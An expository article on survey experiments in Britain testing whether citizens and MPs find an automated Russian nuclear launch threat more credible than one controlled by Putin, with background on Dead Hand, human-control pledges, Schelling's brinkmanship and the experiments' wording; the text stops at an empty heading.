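# Public Judgments of Automated and Human-Controlled Nuclear Threats in Survey Experiments

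## Nuclear threats, automated launch systems and survey experiments

Political scientists have asked whether people take a nuclear threat more seriously when a computer rather than a leader would decide whether to launch. Most of the evidence comes from *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), which reports three survey experiments in the United Kingdom about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. British citizens thought a nuclear strike was more likely when a computer would decide. Members of Parliament thought it was about equally likely either way, but they were somewhat less willing to defy the automated threat.

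An automated threat is a nuclear threat that a computer system would carry out without a further human decision once its trigger conditions are met. A human-controlled threat, which Schwartz and Horowitz call "non-automated", can be just as explicit, but a leader must still decide to carry it out. Both are part of a long-running debate about whether nuclear threats work at all.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

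Coercion means threatening to hurt another state in order to influence what it does. Deterrence is coercion meant to prevent an action, such as an invasion, while compellence is meant to make a state act, for instance by withdrawing its troops or giving up territory. Scholars generally think compellence is harder than deterrence. A government that gives in to compellence does so publicly, which leaders hate. People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new, and a state that hands over land or weapons is in a worse position when the next demand arrives.

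In practice, deterrence and compellence overlap. In the British scenario, Russia has already invaded Estonia and warns NATO, the Western military alliance, not to strike its forces there. The threat looks like deterrence because NATO has not yet struck, but it also looks like compellence because NATO has promised to defend Estonia and Russia is asking it to break that promise. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the classification open.

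A red line is the action that the threatening state says it will punish. A threat's credibility is how likely the audience thinks nuclear use is if somebody crosses the red line, which the experiments record as a percentage chance. Its effectiveness is how far it turns the audience against crossing the line, which the experiments measure on a seven-point scale. A credible threat can still fail if the audience cares enough about Estonia.

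Nuclear threats are hard to make credible. Some targets have a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive any attack for them to hit back with devastating force. Carrying out a threat against such a target would probably destroy the country that made it, so the target has good reason to suspect a bluff. Threats against states without nuclear weapons have a milder version of the problem, because breaking the long record of non-use would have enormous political and economic consequences. The exception is a threat to retaliate against a major nuclear attack on the homeland, which nearly everyone believes.

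Scholars disagree about how much nuclear threats can achieve beyond self-defence. In a 2017 book, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used statistics and case histories to study the record and found little sign that nuclear weapons help with anything else, because "it is exceedingly difficult to make coercive nuclear threats believable". Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999, in which Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its arsenal would make India accept the result, and failed. Matthew Kroenig's *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) is the standard reference for the opposing view that superiority over an opponent's nuclear forces gives a state leverage. Others who believe nuclear threats can work rely on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of brinkmanship, in which a leader only needs to convince an opponent that he has raised the risk of nuclear war,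 even if he would not deliberately choose it. The central question is whether a state can gain from raising the risk of a war that it would be irrational to start deliberately. Handing the launch decision to a machine tests that idea about as directly as possible, because it removes the leader's chance to reconsider.

### What counts as an automated launch system

Schwartz and Horowitz define nuclear automation as a computer system that, once a person has turned it on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. The definition covers both systems that follow fixed rules, such as launching when sensors give a certain reading, and machine-learning models that draw their own inferences from data.

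Most proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces concern tasks other than deciding to launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system through which a leader learns of an attack, consults, and gives orders to the forces. Within it, AI could sort radar and satellite data, flag a faulty sensor or rank a president's options without making the launch decision. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear arms control and AI policy, draws this distinction in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because AI will be very useful for warning and detection, and argues that the president's decision to use the weapons is what should be protected. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because a president with minutes to act on a machine's assessment may have little more than formal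 control. But such a president can still refuse to launch, while an automated launch system has no step at which a person could refuse.

The nearest thing to a real example is Soviet. Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, dates from the Cold War, and it worked roughly like this:

1. Once activated, the system watched for a nuclear attack through a network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
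2. If the sensors indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were dead too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official on duty in a protected bunker.
4. The bunker crew, three officers in the account that Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, gives, would then fire small command rockets. These would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining Soviet missiles.

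Perimeter, some version of which may still be running, was semi-automated. The system determined who could launch, but officers in the bunker still had to carry out the launch and could in principle have done nothing. It was also meant to respond to a nuclear attack that had already landed. The automated threat in the British experiments involves no officer in the launch, and its trigger is a conventional NATO operation. Perimeter is therefore more a precedent for the technology than for the threat.

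McGuire says in ChinaTalk that Moscow built such a system because the Russians did not trust their own people to carry out a launch order, especially after a strike that killed the leadership. By McGuire's account, the United States did not build one because it trains its crews heavily and expects them to obey. This is an American official's view of a rival, but it fits the system's design, which deals with the loss of the leadership and little else.

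In 2019, American deterrence experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a US equivalent of Perimeter in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles had left presidents too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that would detect an attack, decide on the reply and direct the forces. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, without having to wait for one to explode. They also listed other options, including a stronger second-strike force, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and placing nuclear weapons near adversaries' borders to push them into arms talks.

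Horowitz, who later co-authored the British experiments, gave Field several objections. People tend to defer to automated systems, which is known as automation bias. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of five incoming American missiles was false. A future officer might trust the computer, or there might be no officer to check it. Nobody can train a warning algorithm on real nuclear missile attacks between countries, because there have been none. The most important objection is that a country whose forces can survive a first strike does not need to hurry. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means somebody has already suffered a first one. That is true, but their system would leave less time to discover that an apparent first strike was a sensor fault.

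### Who has promised to keep a human in control

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of its nuclear policy, to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France followed with their own versions of the pledge the same year. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a shorter statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, only the same sentence in both governments' accounts of a meeting.

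Russia has made no such pledge, which is one reason it suits its role in the British experiments. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the European Union welcomed the American, British, French and Chinese commitments and called on Russia and the other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments. It listed none from India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Earlier drafts of the conference document included language on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reported that only Russia opposed this language, and the final draft omitted it. The conference then failed to agree on any document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes this failure mainly to a dispute between the United States and Iran.

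In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. The earlier committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations record lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the nine. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to Mennesson and Harjani (2026) in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Britain and France thus opposed a text whose central demand resembles their own policy. Their pledges still stand, but the votes suggest that they want to keep them voluntary.

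The American and Chinese statements of 2026 are broader and vaguer. The Chinese list of results from Xi's state visit to Washington in September, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), included an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but nothing about who launches nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike is presumably a major military operation, though Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has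 explained how the understanding will work. The United States appears to be keeping the older nuclear pledge, as ChinaTalk cites a Pentagon spokesman saying that the policy has not changed.

AI is meanwhile moving into the work surrounding the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission. The arms control advocate Daryl Kimball quoted the remark with alarm in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), but the commander was talking about analysing large streams of data. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) say that the Pentagon gives AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence and office work, with some use in protecting nuclear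 networks from hackers. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems are semi-automated, but human operators still interpret what they detect. Even a keen advocate such as Peters (2026), who wants models that estimate how China would react to various American strikes, rejects letting a computer choose to launch in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

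### How a survey experiment works

There is very little historical evidence of how people respond to automated nuclear threats. Perimeter was a means of retaliation, and there are no usable data on automated systems in nuclear coercion. Confrontations between nuclear powers are scarce even without automation, and Kargil is the only direct conflict between them that meets political scientists' usual definition of a war. A handful of real cases would not settle the matter, because a government reckless enough to automate its arsenal would probably be frightening for other reasons, and nobody could tell how much of its adversary's fear was due to the automation.

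Researchers can get around this with a survey experiment, in which they invent a crisis and vary one part of it. They write two versions of the scenario, called treatments, and randomly assign each respondent to read one. With enough respondents, random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in politics, age, dread of nuclear war and every other trait, measured or not. Everyone then answers the same outcome questions, such as the percentage chance that Russia will use a nuclear weapon if NATO strikes.

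The result is a subtraction:

effect of automation = average answer after the automated threat − average answer after the human-controlled threat

If the averages were a hypothetical 50 percent for the automated threat and 40 percent for the human-controlled one, automation would have added ten percentage points. This is a difference between group averages, so some respondents may well have found the computer less alarming. Chance also produces small gaps between groups, so researchers report a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two versions had the same effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

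A survey with many questions is likely to produce a statistically significant difference by chance, and a researcher could build a theory around it afterwards. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file dated predictions before they collect data, so that readers can check the published claims against them. Schwartz and Horowitz filed theirs with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They predicted that automated threats would be more credible and would increase both willingness to back down and fear of accidents. They also expected these threats to make Russia seem more threatening, increase support for military spending and reduce support for giving up Britain's nuclear weapons.

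## Why handing the decision to a machine might make a threat more believable

The time to carry out a nuclear threat comes only after the threat has failed. If NATO strikes Russian troops in Estonia despite the warning, a nuclear launch can no longer prevent the strike, and it invites a nuclear reply. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation gets around this problem, in roughly these steps:

1. Carrying out the threat would be ruinous for the state that made it.
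2. A leader who still controls the decision may therefore back out, and the target knows this.
3. A computer launches when it detects its trigger, whatever the consequences, unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.
4. A leader who hands the decision to the computer therefore raises the chance of nuclear use that the target should expect.
5. A target that expects nuclear use is more likely to back down.

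Handing the decision to a machine is an extreme case of tying hands, which means making a threat believable by giving up the freedom not to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's explanation of the appeal: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

### The game of chicken

The standard model of such a contest is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's. The numbers are invented, but the game is chicken as long as each driver prefers winning to a draw, a draw to losing, and losing to a crash.

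| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A drives straight** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Neither driver has a move that is best in all cases. A should drive straight if B is going to swerve, and swerve if B is not, so each tries to convince the other that he will never swerve. If A pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it, A can no longer swerve, which removes the top row of the table. B now gets −1 if he swerves and −100 if he drives straight, so he swerves, and A wins because he gave up one of his options.

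With these payoffs, B does better by swerving whenever the chance that A will drive straight is above 1 percent, and a worse crash would lower that threshold. A state with nuclear weapons may therefore gain a lot from a fairly small risk.

The trick works only if B sees A throw out the steering wheel in time to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels, neither can swerve and both die.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

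Schelling also considered threats in which a leader gives up only part of his control over what happens. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a leader should normally threaten that he *will* act, not that he *may*, because saying "may" reveals that he still has a choice, and the target can guess what he will choose. The exception is a threat where "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". A false alarm, a mechanical failure or a panicking officer could start a war that neither government wants, and a leader can make such events more likely without deciding to fight. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and brinkmanship means using it deliberately.

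Schelling imagined two mountaineers tied together near a cliff edge. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel, where he might fall without meaning to, until the other gives in.

A threat that only risks war has an advantage over a firm commitment, because war may still be avoided if the threat fails. A leader who creates a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and fails to deter the enemy still has a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. He can also raise the risk in stages. Schelling described the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip wires, each connected to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war would rise as a Soviet attack moved from one wire to the next.

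The usual historical example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put a naval blockade around Cuba to get Soviet missiles removed. The blockade made an exchange of fire more likely, and events then made the danger more vivid. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) describes how a confused American pilot strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another American plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false missile warnings. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk.

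A perfectly reliable automated launch system would not be brinkmanship in this sense, because it would leave nothing to chance. It would be an irrevocable commitment, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. In practice it is a gamble, because the target cannot be sure that the system is on, that it works, or that nobody will switch it off in time. The gamble is also much bigger than Schelling's theory calls for. He reasoned that the best threat is the smallest one that works, since any threat might be carried out by accident. For example, a leader who could get his way with a 5 percent risk of nuclear war has no good reason to build a machine that raises the risk to 80 percent.

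### Other ways to tie a leader's hands

Long before anyone proposed a launch computer, leaders could make it harder to back out of a threat, for example by making it in public. Leaders who then back down may lose support at home, a loss that political scientists call audience costs, and this risk gives them a reason to follow through. The loss seems to depend on how explicit the threat was. *Out of the Loop*, the preprint of Schwartz and Horowitz's (2025) study, cites survey experiments in which Americans punished leaders for dropping an explicit nuclear threat but not for dropping an ambiguous one, meaning a warning that does not mention nuclear use. Still, a leader may reasonably prefer losing an election to carrying out a threat that could get the capital destroyed.

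Delegation to officers works differently from automation because it gives the decision to people who may be bolder than politicians or harder to restrain. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling mentions proposals to give German troops direct control of nuclear weapons. Supporters argued that the Germans would be less reluctant than the Americans to use them, and that Soviet leaders knew it.

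A government can also put its forces on high alert, which raises the risk of an accident or a hasty reaction to a false alarm, or its leader can cultivate a reputation for madness. Schelling's example of such a reputation comes from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists walks past the London police unharmed. He carries a bomb in his coat with one hand on the detonator, and the police believe he would use it. Schelling thought this a poor model for the United States, since a country cannot easily change its character, and becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats.

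The chemist still has to squeeze the detonator, and Pauly and McDermott make the same point about nuclear brinkmanship in general. Unless a doomsday machine already exists, they write, "leaders still must make a conscious choice to use nuclear weapons". After a downed aircraft or a false alarm, someone has to decide how to respond. An officer with delegated authority also has to decide, and may be just as unwilling as the president to end the world. Schwartz and Horowitz build on this passage, arguing that automation differs from the older methods because it can remove the last human decision instead of making one choice more likely.

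But Pauly and McDermott's main argument gives less support to the idea that automation makes threats more believable. Robert Powell had earlier objected to Schelling that nothing is left to chance if leaders keep control of escalation and the final step would be irrational. Pauly and McDermott reply that chance and choice can exist together because people are not that dependable. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose his temper after a humiliation, or misread what another country's forces are doing. His opponent cannot be sure what he will do and so has reason to be afraid.

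If that is right, human-controlled threats are already more believable than step 2 suggests, so automation adds less. How much it adds depends on what the target thinks of the leader it replaces. A leader known for his rages might even lose some credibility by handing the decision to a computer that launches only in response to one particular sensor reading.

### How sure the target has to be

Schwartz and Horowitz make their argument in words. The two formulas below are simplifications for the sake of illustration, and neither comes from their article. The first gives the chance of nuclear use that a target should expect when it is unsure whether the automated system is really on:

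p = q·a + (1 − q)·h

- p is the chance of nuclear use that the target expects if it crosses the red line.
- q is the chance, in the target's view, that the automated system is really on.
- a is the chance of nuclear use if the system is on.
- h is the chance of nuclear use if a leader still controls the decision.

Suppose the target thinks the claim is probably false (q = 0.4) and puts a at 0.8 and h at 0.5. Then p = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. Without any automated system, p would be 0.50, so the claim adds 12 percentage points even though the target doubts it.

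The gain is always q × (a − h). Schwartz and Horowitz say that their argument requires only a non-zero probability that the system is on. Under the formula, this is correct as long as the machine is more likely to launch than the leader, but the gain is tiny when that probability is tiny. With q at 0.01, the claim would add 0.3 of a percentage point, which is too small to notice in a nuclear crisis. The gain is also small, even when q is high, if the target thinks the leader is nearly as likely to launch as the machine.

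The formula also assumes that the announcement does not change the target's opinion of the leader, but it might well do so. Only an unusually reckless leader would say such a thing, which is a reason to raise h. But if the target decides that he is lying about the machine, it may conclude that he is bluffing about everything else too, which is a reason to lower h.

### Someone still has to switch it on

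Automated threats still depend on human choices. As Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge, people have to design the system, activate it and leave any override unused. A target can doubt any of these steps.

The decision to activate the machine seems to raise the original problem one step earlier, since a leader too sensible to start a nuclear war might also refuse to switch on a machine that could start one. Schelling answered that launching brings near-certain ruin, while switching on the machine brings only a risk of it, which may be small if the opponent understands the trigger and can control its own forces. Under those conditions, he thought, it would not be crazy to arrange things so that one had to carry out the threat. The conditions are hard to meet in a crisis, when a stray pilot or a misunderstood message could set off the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that leaders may hate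 losing personal control, and that the target's belief will depend on the stakes, the country's technology and how much risk its leader seems willing to take.

An automated threat works only if someone leaves the system on. Schelling doubted that the Soviet Union would ever believe the United States had truly bound itself, since Soviet leaders would expect Washington to reconsider and find a way to give them "one more chance". An off switch makes that expectation reasonable. If the target believes the leader will turn the system off as NATO's aircraft take off, the threat is in effect human-controlled again, and its believability falls towards that of an ordinary human-controlled threat. Removing the switch makes the threat more believable, but it also means that nobody can stop a launch based on a faulty sensor.

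A secret automatic system deters nobody. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds an automatic doomsday machine but puts off announcing it for a few days, during which an American general orders an attack. A state could also announce a system it has not built, which costs much less than building one. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling notes that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time. The threat may have frightened somebody, but a target that has heard such threats before will want evidence that the system is on, and this is hard for a state to prove.

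### Why more danger does not always mean more leverage

Even a threat that everyone believes will fail if giving in does not make the target safer. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, insists that the pain has to appear to depend on what the victim does. A threat to hurt someone who disobeys is useless without some assurance, perhaps unspoken, of not hurting him if he obeys. The second formula expresses this. The target should back down when:

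(D − C)·L > V

- D is the chance of nuclear use if the target crosses the red line, so it is the p of the first formula.
- C is the chance of nuclear use if the target holds back.
- L is the loss that the target would suffer from nuclear use.
- V is the value to the target of intervening, in the same units as L.

If the target intervenes, it gains V and faces an expected loss of D·L. If it holds back, it gives up V and still faces an expected loss of C·L. The threatening state's leverage therefore depends on D − C, the extra danger that comes from intervening, and not on D alone.

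The next table uses invented numbers, with L at 100 and V at 45.

| Threat | D | C | (D − C)·L | Better choice for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled | 0.50 | 0.10 | 40 | Intervene |
| Automated, with no added accident risk | 0.62 | 0.10 | 52 | Back down |
| Automated, with added accident risk | 0.62 | 0.25 | 37 | Intervene |

The situation in the bottom row is the most dangerous of the three, but it gives the threatening state the least leverage. The target gains less by complying, because even full compliance leaves it with a one-in-four chance of suffering a nuclear strike.

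Schelling used a guard dog as an everyday example of the problem. A dog that bites trespassers may also bite passers-by. If both kinds of bite increase in proportion, a fiercer dog still gives trespassers more reason to stay out, though its owner is responsible for more bitten passers-by. But the dog is a worse guard dog than before if it becomes much more dangerous to passers-by and only slightly more dangerous to trespassers.

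Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents could still help the threatening state, because the target may back down to avoid one. This works if backing down ends the danger. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car might crash before the hitchhiker obeys, but once he does, the driver can slow down. An automated launch system gives similar leverage only if the target expects the other side to switch it off afterwards. The threat in the British experiments, as Schwartz and Horowitz print it, includes no promise to switch the system off.

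This formula leaves out some factors in real decisions. A government might refuse to yield because it expects further demands, or yield because it will not accept even a slight risk of nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz add that an unprecedented automated threat might give the threatened state's leaders a better excuse to offer their voters for backing down, which would help the threatening state even if D and C stayed the same.

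### The six predictions

The six preregistered predictions about automated threats in the published article are that, compared with human-controlled threats, they will be more credible (H1) and produce more willingness to back down (H2), a stronger sense that the other country is a threat (H3), more support for military spending (H4), less support for nuclear disarmament (H5) and more fear of accidental use (H6). The preprint numbers these predictions from H6 onwards because its first five compare explicit threats with ambiguous ones.

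Schwartz and Horowitz treat credibility as a key reason why a threat works, so H2 builds on H1. They expect automated threats to be more effective than human-controlled ones in both deterrence and compellence, though not to work every time.

H3, H4 and H5 are about the drawbacks of automating a nuclear threat. Many people already dislike weapons that choose their own targets, so an automated threat might alarm the target state's public and lead that state to rearm. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the harm to the threatening state would be spread over years, while any gain in credibility would come during the crisis, when its leader needs it. A leader in a hurry might accept the later harm for the immediate gain.

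Schwartz and Horowitz based H6 on the expectation that people would trust the computer less than the president. They reasoned that the technology is unfamiliar, automated software contributed to the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, chatbots make mistakes, and films about computers with nuclear weapons usually end badly. Automation bias might have the opposite effect, leading people to trust the computer more.

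H1 and H6 are predictions about D and C, and they have opposite implications for H2. Someone who thinks computers malfunction will give a higher chance of nuclear use whether or not NATO strikes, even if they don't accept the argument about tied hands. If automation raised D and C by the same amount, H1 and H6 would both be correct, but the second formula would give no reason to expect H2.

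## How the experiments were built and what their wording compares

To test these predictions, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had handed the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a computer. Their main findings come from comparing answers to two short texts, so the exact wording of those texts matters a lot.

### What a respondent reads and answers

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin is still president. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, with Russia holding large parts of the east but not Kyiv. Respondents also read how Russia's forces compare with NATO's, and that Russia still has a large stockpile of high-yield and lower-yield nuclear weapons. All respondents read the same background, and Schwartz and Horowitz did not need to predict the end of the war in Ukraine correctly as long as everyone pictured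 the same ending.

In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz describe what the citizens in Studies 1 and 2 did next:

1. They read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them. They also read that Russia's "early-warning radar and satellite systems could detect it" if NATO did either. Putin does not mention using nuclear weapons.
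2. They answered the outcome questions.
3. They learned that an alternative version of the scenario would follow, with the same basic details.
4. They read either the human-controlled threat or the automated threat, at random.
5. They answered the outcome questions again.

Both nuclear threats open with the same sentence, in which Russia says it will "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because people might not believe a threat to launch a massive barrage, whether humans or an automated system controlled it.

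The outcome questions cover:

- how likely a Russian nuclear strike would be, as a percentage, if NATO attacked with missiles or aircraft (credibility)
- how far the respondent supports or opposes Britain using missiles or strike aircraft alongside other NATO forces, which would cross the red line (effectiveness)
- whether the respondent would support other kinds of military action to help Estonia
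- how likely Russia is to use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO does not cross the red line (perceived accident risk)
- how threatening Russia seems, whether Britain should spend more on its military, and whether it should abolish its nuclear arsenal

The credibility question measures respondents' estimate of D in the second formula, the chance of nuclear use if the target crosses the red line. The accident question covers most of C, the chance of nuclear use if the target holds back, but leaves out a deliberate, unprovoked Russian strike on NATO. The question about other military action shows whether a threat also deters people from actions that Putin has not forbidden.

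On the effectiveness question, someone who opposes all wars will oppose the strike whatever Putin announces, and so will look like a person who has backed down. The level of opposition is therefore a poor measure of the threat's effect. Only the gap between the two groups is informative, because random assignment gives each group about the same share of pacifists.

### Why Russia, Estonia and Britain

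Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, often makes nuclear threats, and has some experience with semi-automated launch through its Perimeter system. An attack on Estonia is at least imaginable. In 2023 Estonia's foreign intelligence service thought an invasion was unlikely within a year but saw a growing danger in the longer term. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite press reports that the Biden administration simulated a Russian demand that the West stop sending arms to Ukraine. According to the same reports, American intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

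Estonia belongs to NATO, so the promise of collective defence in Article 5 of the alliance's treaty covers it. Britain leads the NATO force stationed there and would probably be involved from the start. It also has its own nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz also give a practical reason for choosing Britain. The polling company YouGov can survey sitting Members of Parliament (MPs), and samples of serving politicians are harder to get in other countries.

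The preprint calls the scenario a relatively hard case for its theory, because Britain has promised to defend Estonia and can retaliate, and Russia has made threats over Ukraine that it did not carry out. The published article instead calls the scenario "neither too hard nor too easy", because Russia has also accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, and its threats may have kept NATO from intervening more directly. The later judgment is better. Most of these considerations affect how people react to any Russian nuclear threat, so they should raise or lower the answers of both groups. The exception is Russia's Perimeter system, which makes an automated threat in particular sound less far-fetched from Moscow.

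Respondents can interpret the threat as deterrence or compellence, depending on whether they see a NATO strike as a new step or as a promise already made. Both groups read about the same red line, so this ambiguity is unlikely to explain the difference between their responses. But it makes it hard to tell whether that difference is evidence about deterrence or compellence, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that later experiments vary the type of coercion directly.

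### Who took part

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Sample | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
| Recruitment | Prolific | Prolific | YouGov |
| Wording | Names who makes the final decision | Leaves that sentence out | Same as Study 2 |
| Threats each person read | Ambiguous, then automated or human-controlled | Ambiguous, then automated or human-controlled | Ambiguous, then both others in random order |
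| Comparison of automated with human-controlled | Between-subjects | Between-subjects | Within-subjects |
| Outcomes | All those listed above | All those listed above | Credibility, effectiveness, perceived accident risk |

A between-subjects design compares people who read different versions, while a within-subjects design compares the same people's answers after each version. Schwartz and Horowitz switched to a within-subjects design for the MPs because dividing 117 people into two groups would have left fewer than 60 for each threat. YouGov also limited the number of questions, so the MPs answered only three kinds of question.

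Prolific is an online platform where volunteers take part in studies. It set quotas so that the sample matched the British census on sex, age and ethnicity, which does not guarantee a match on politics or interest in defence. Its users also have a lot of practice at answering surveys. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that the median American respondent on Prolific took 30 surveys a month, compared with two for the median member of a panel recruited by random sampling. British users may well be similar. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two threats from these problems, but it does not protect absolute figures, such as estimates of the average percentage chance that British people would give.

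The party makeup of the MPs surveyed was close to that of the House of Commons. About 67 percent were Labour, compared with 61 percent of the House, and 18 percent were Conservative, compared with 18.6 percent.

Ordinary citizens will not be consulted about a strike on Russian forces, but Schwartz and Horowitz draw on earlier research on politicians to argue that public opinion still matters. In one experiment, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Public support for backing down likewise makes it politically easier for a government to do so.

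### What differs between the two threats

After the shared opening sentence, the two texts in Study 1 part ways.

| | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | "Putin would make the final decision whether or not to use nuclear weapons" | "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision" |
| Technology | None | Russia's artificial intelligence systems launch the weapon |
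| Public statements | Putin threatens a nuclear strike | Putin threatens a nuclear strike and announces that the response will be "completely automated" |
| Trigger | NATO "uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces in Estonia" | The same, but early-warning systems must "detect a NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft" |
| Confirmed by British and American intelligence | Putin has given the order to the military | Putin has given the order, and the launch system "has been turned on" |

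The theory concerns only the difference in the top row. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide, explains that random assignment lets researchers interpret a gap in answers as the effect of the difference between the conditions. Here that difference includes all five rows, and several of the other four could change answers for reasons unrelated to the argument about tied hands.

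The respondents read about an automated system that uses AI, although automated systems need not use it. Some might have given a higher chance of nuclear use out of a general dread of AI. None of the three studies included a version with a rule-based computer, which would have helped to separate the effect of automation from the effect of mentioning AI.

The extra announcement matters because a public threat by itself makes it harder for a leader to back down. Putin commits himself publicly once in the human-controlled version and twice in the automated one, the second time in more detail. The automated text is also longer, with 82 words after the shared sentence compared with 30 in the human-controlled text, and the added detail alone may make a disaster easier to picture.

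A less obvious difference is what would trigger a launch. In the shared sentence, NATO has to use its weapons against Russian forces in Estonia. Read literally, the automated version has the computer launch if it detects a NATO missile launch, with no mention of where the missile is going, or a deployment of strike aircraft, which could describe jets moving to a base in Poland. A careful reader should therefore expect a launch in more situations, including some in which NATO has not done what Putin warned against. That would raise the answers to the accident question even among people who fully trust Russian software. According to the preprint, everyone had already read about early-warning radar and satellites in the ambiguous version, but only the automated group was told that a reading from them would be enough to trigger a launch.

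Finally, respondents in both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed Putin's order, so neither threat is mere talk. But the automated group also learns that the system is on. In the first formula, this pushes q, the chance that the automated system is really on, close to 1 for anyone who trusts the agencies. Schwartz and Horowitz chose this wording to compare both threats in a strong form, so the experiments cannot show how people react to a claim of automation that might be a bluff. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they acknowledge that they told respondents the system existed and that a real state would find this very hard to prove. A state would be very unlikely to hand over the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it.

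### What readers infer beyond the text

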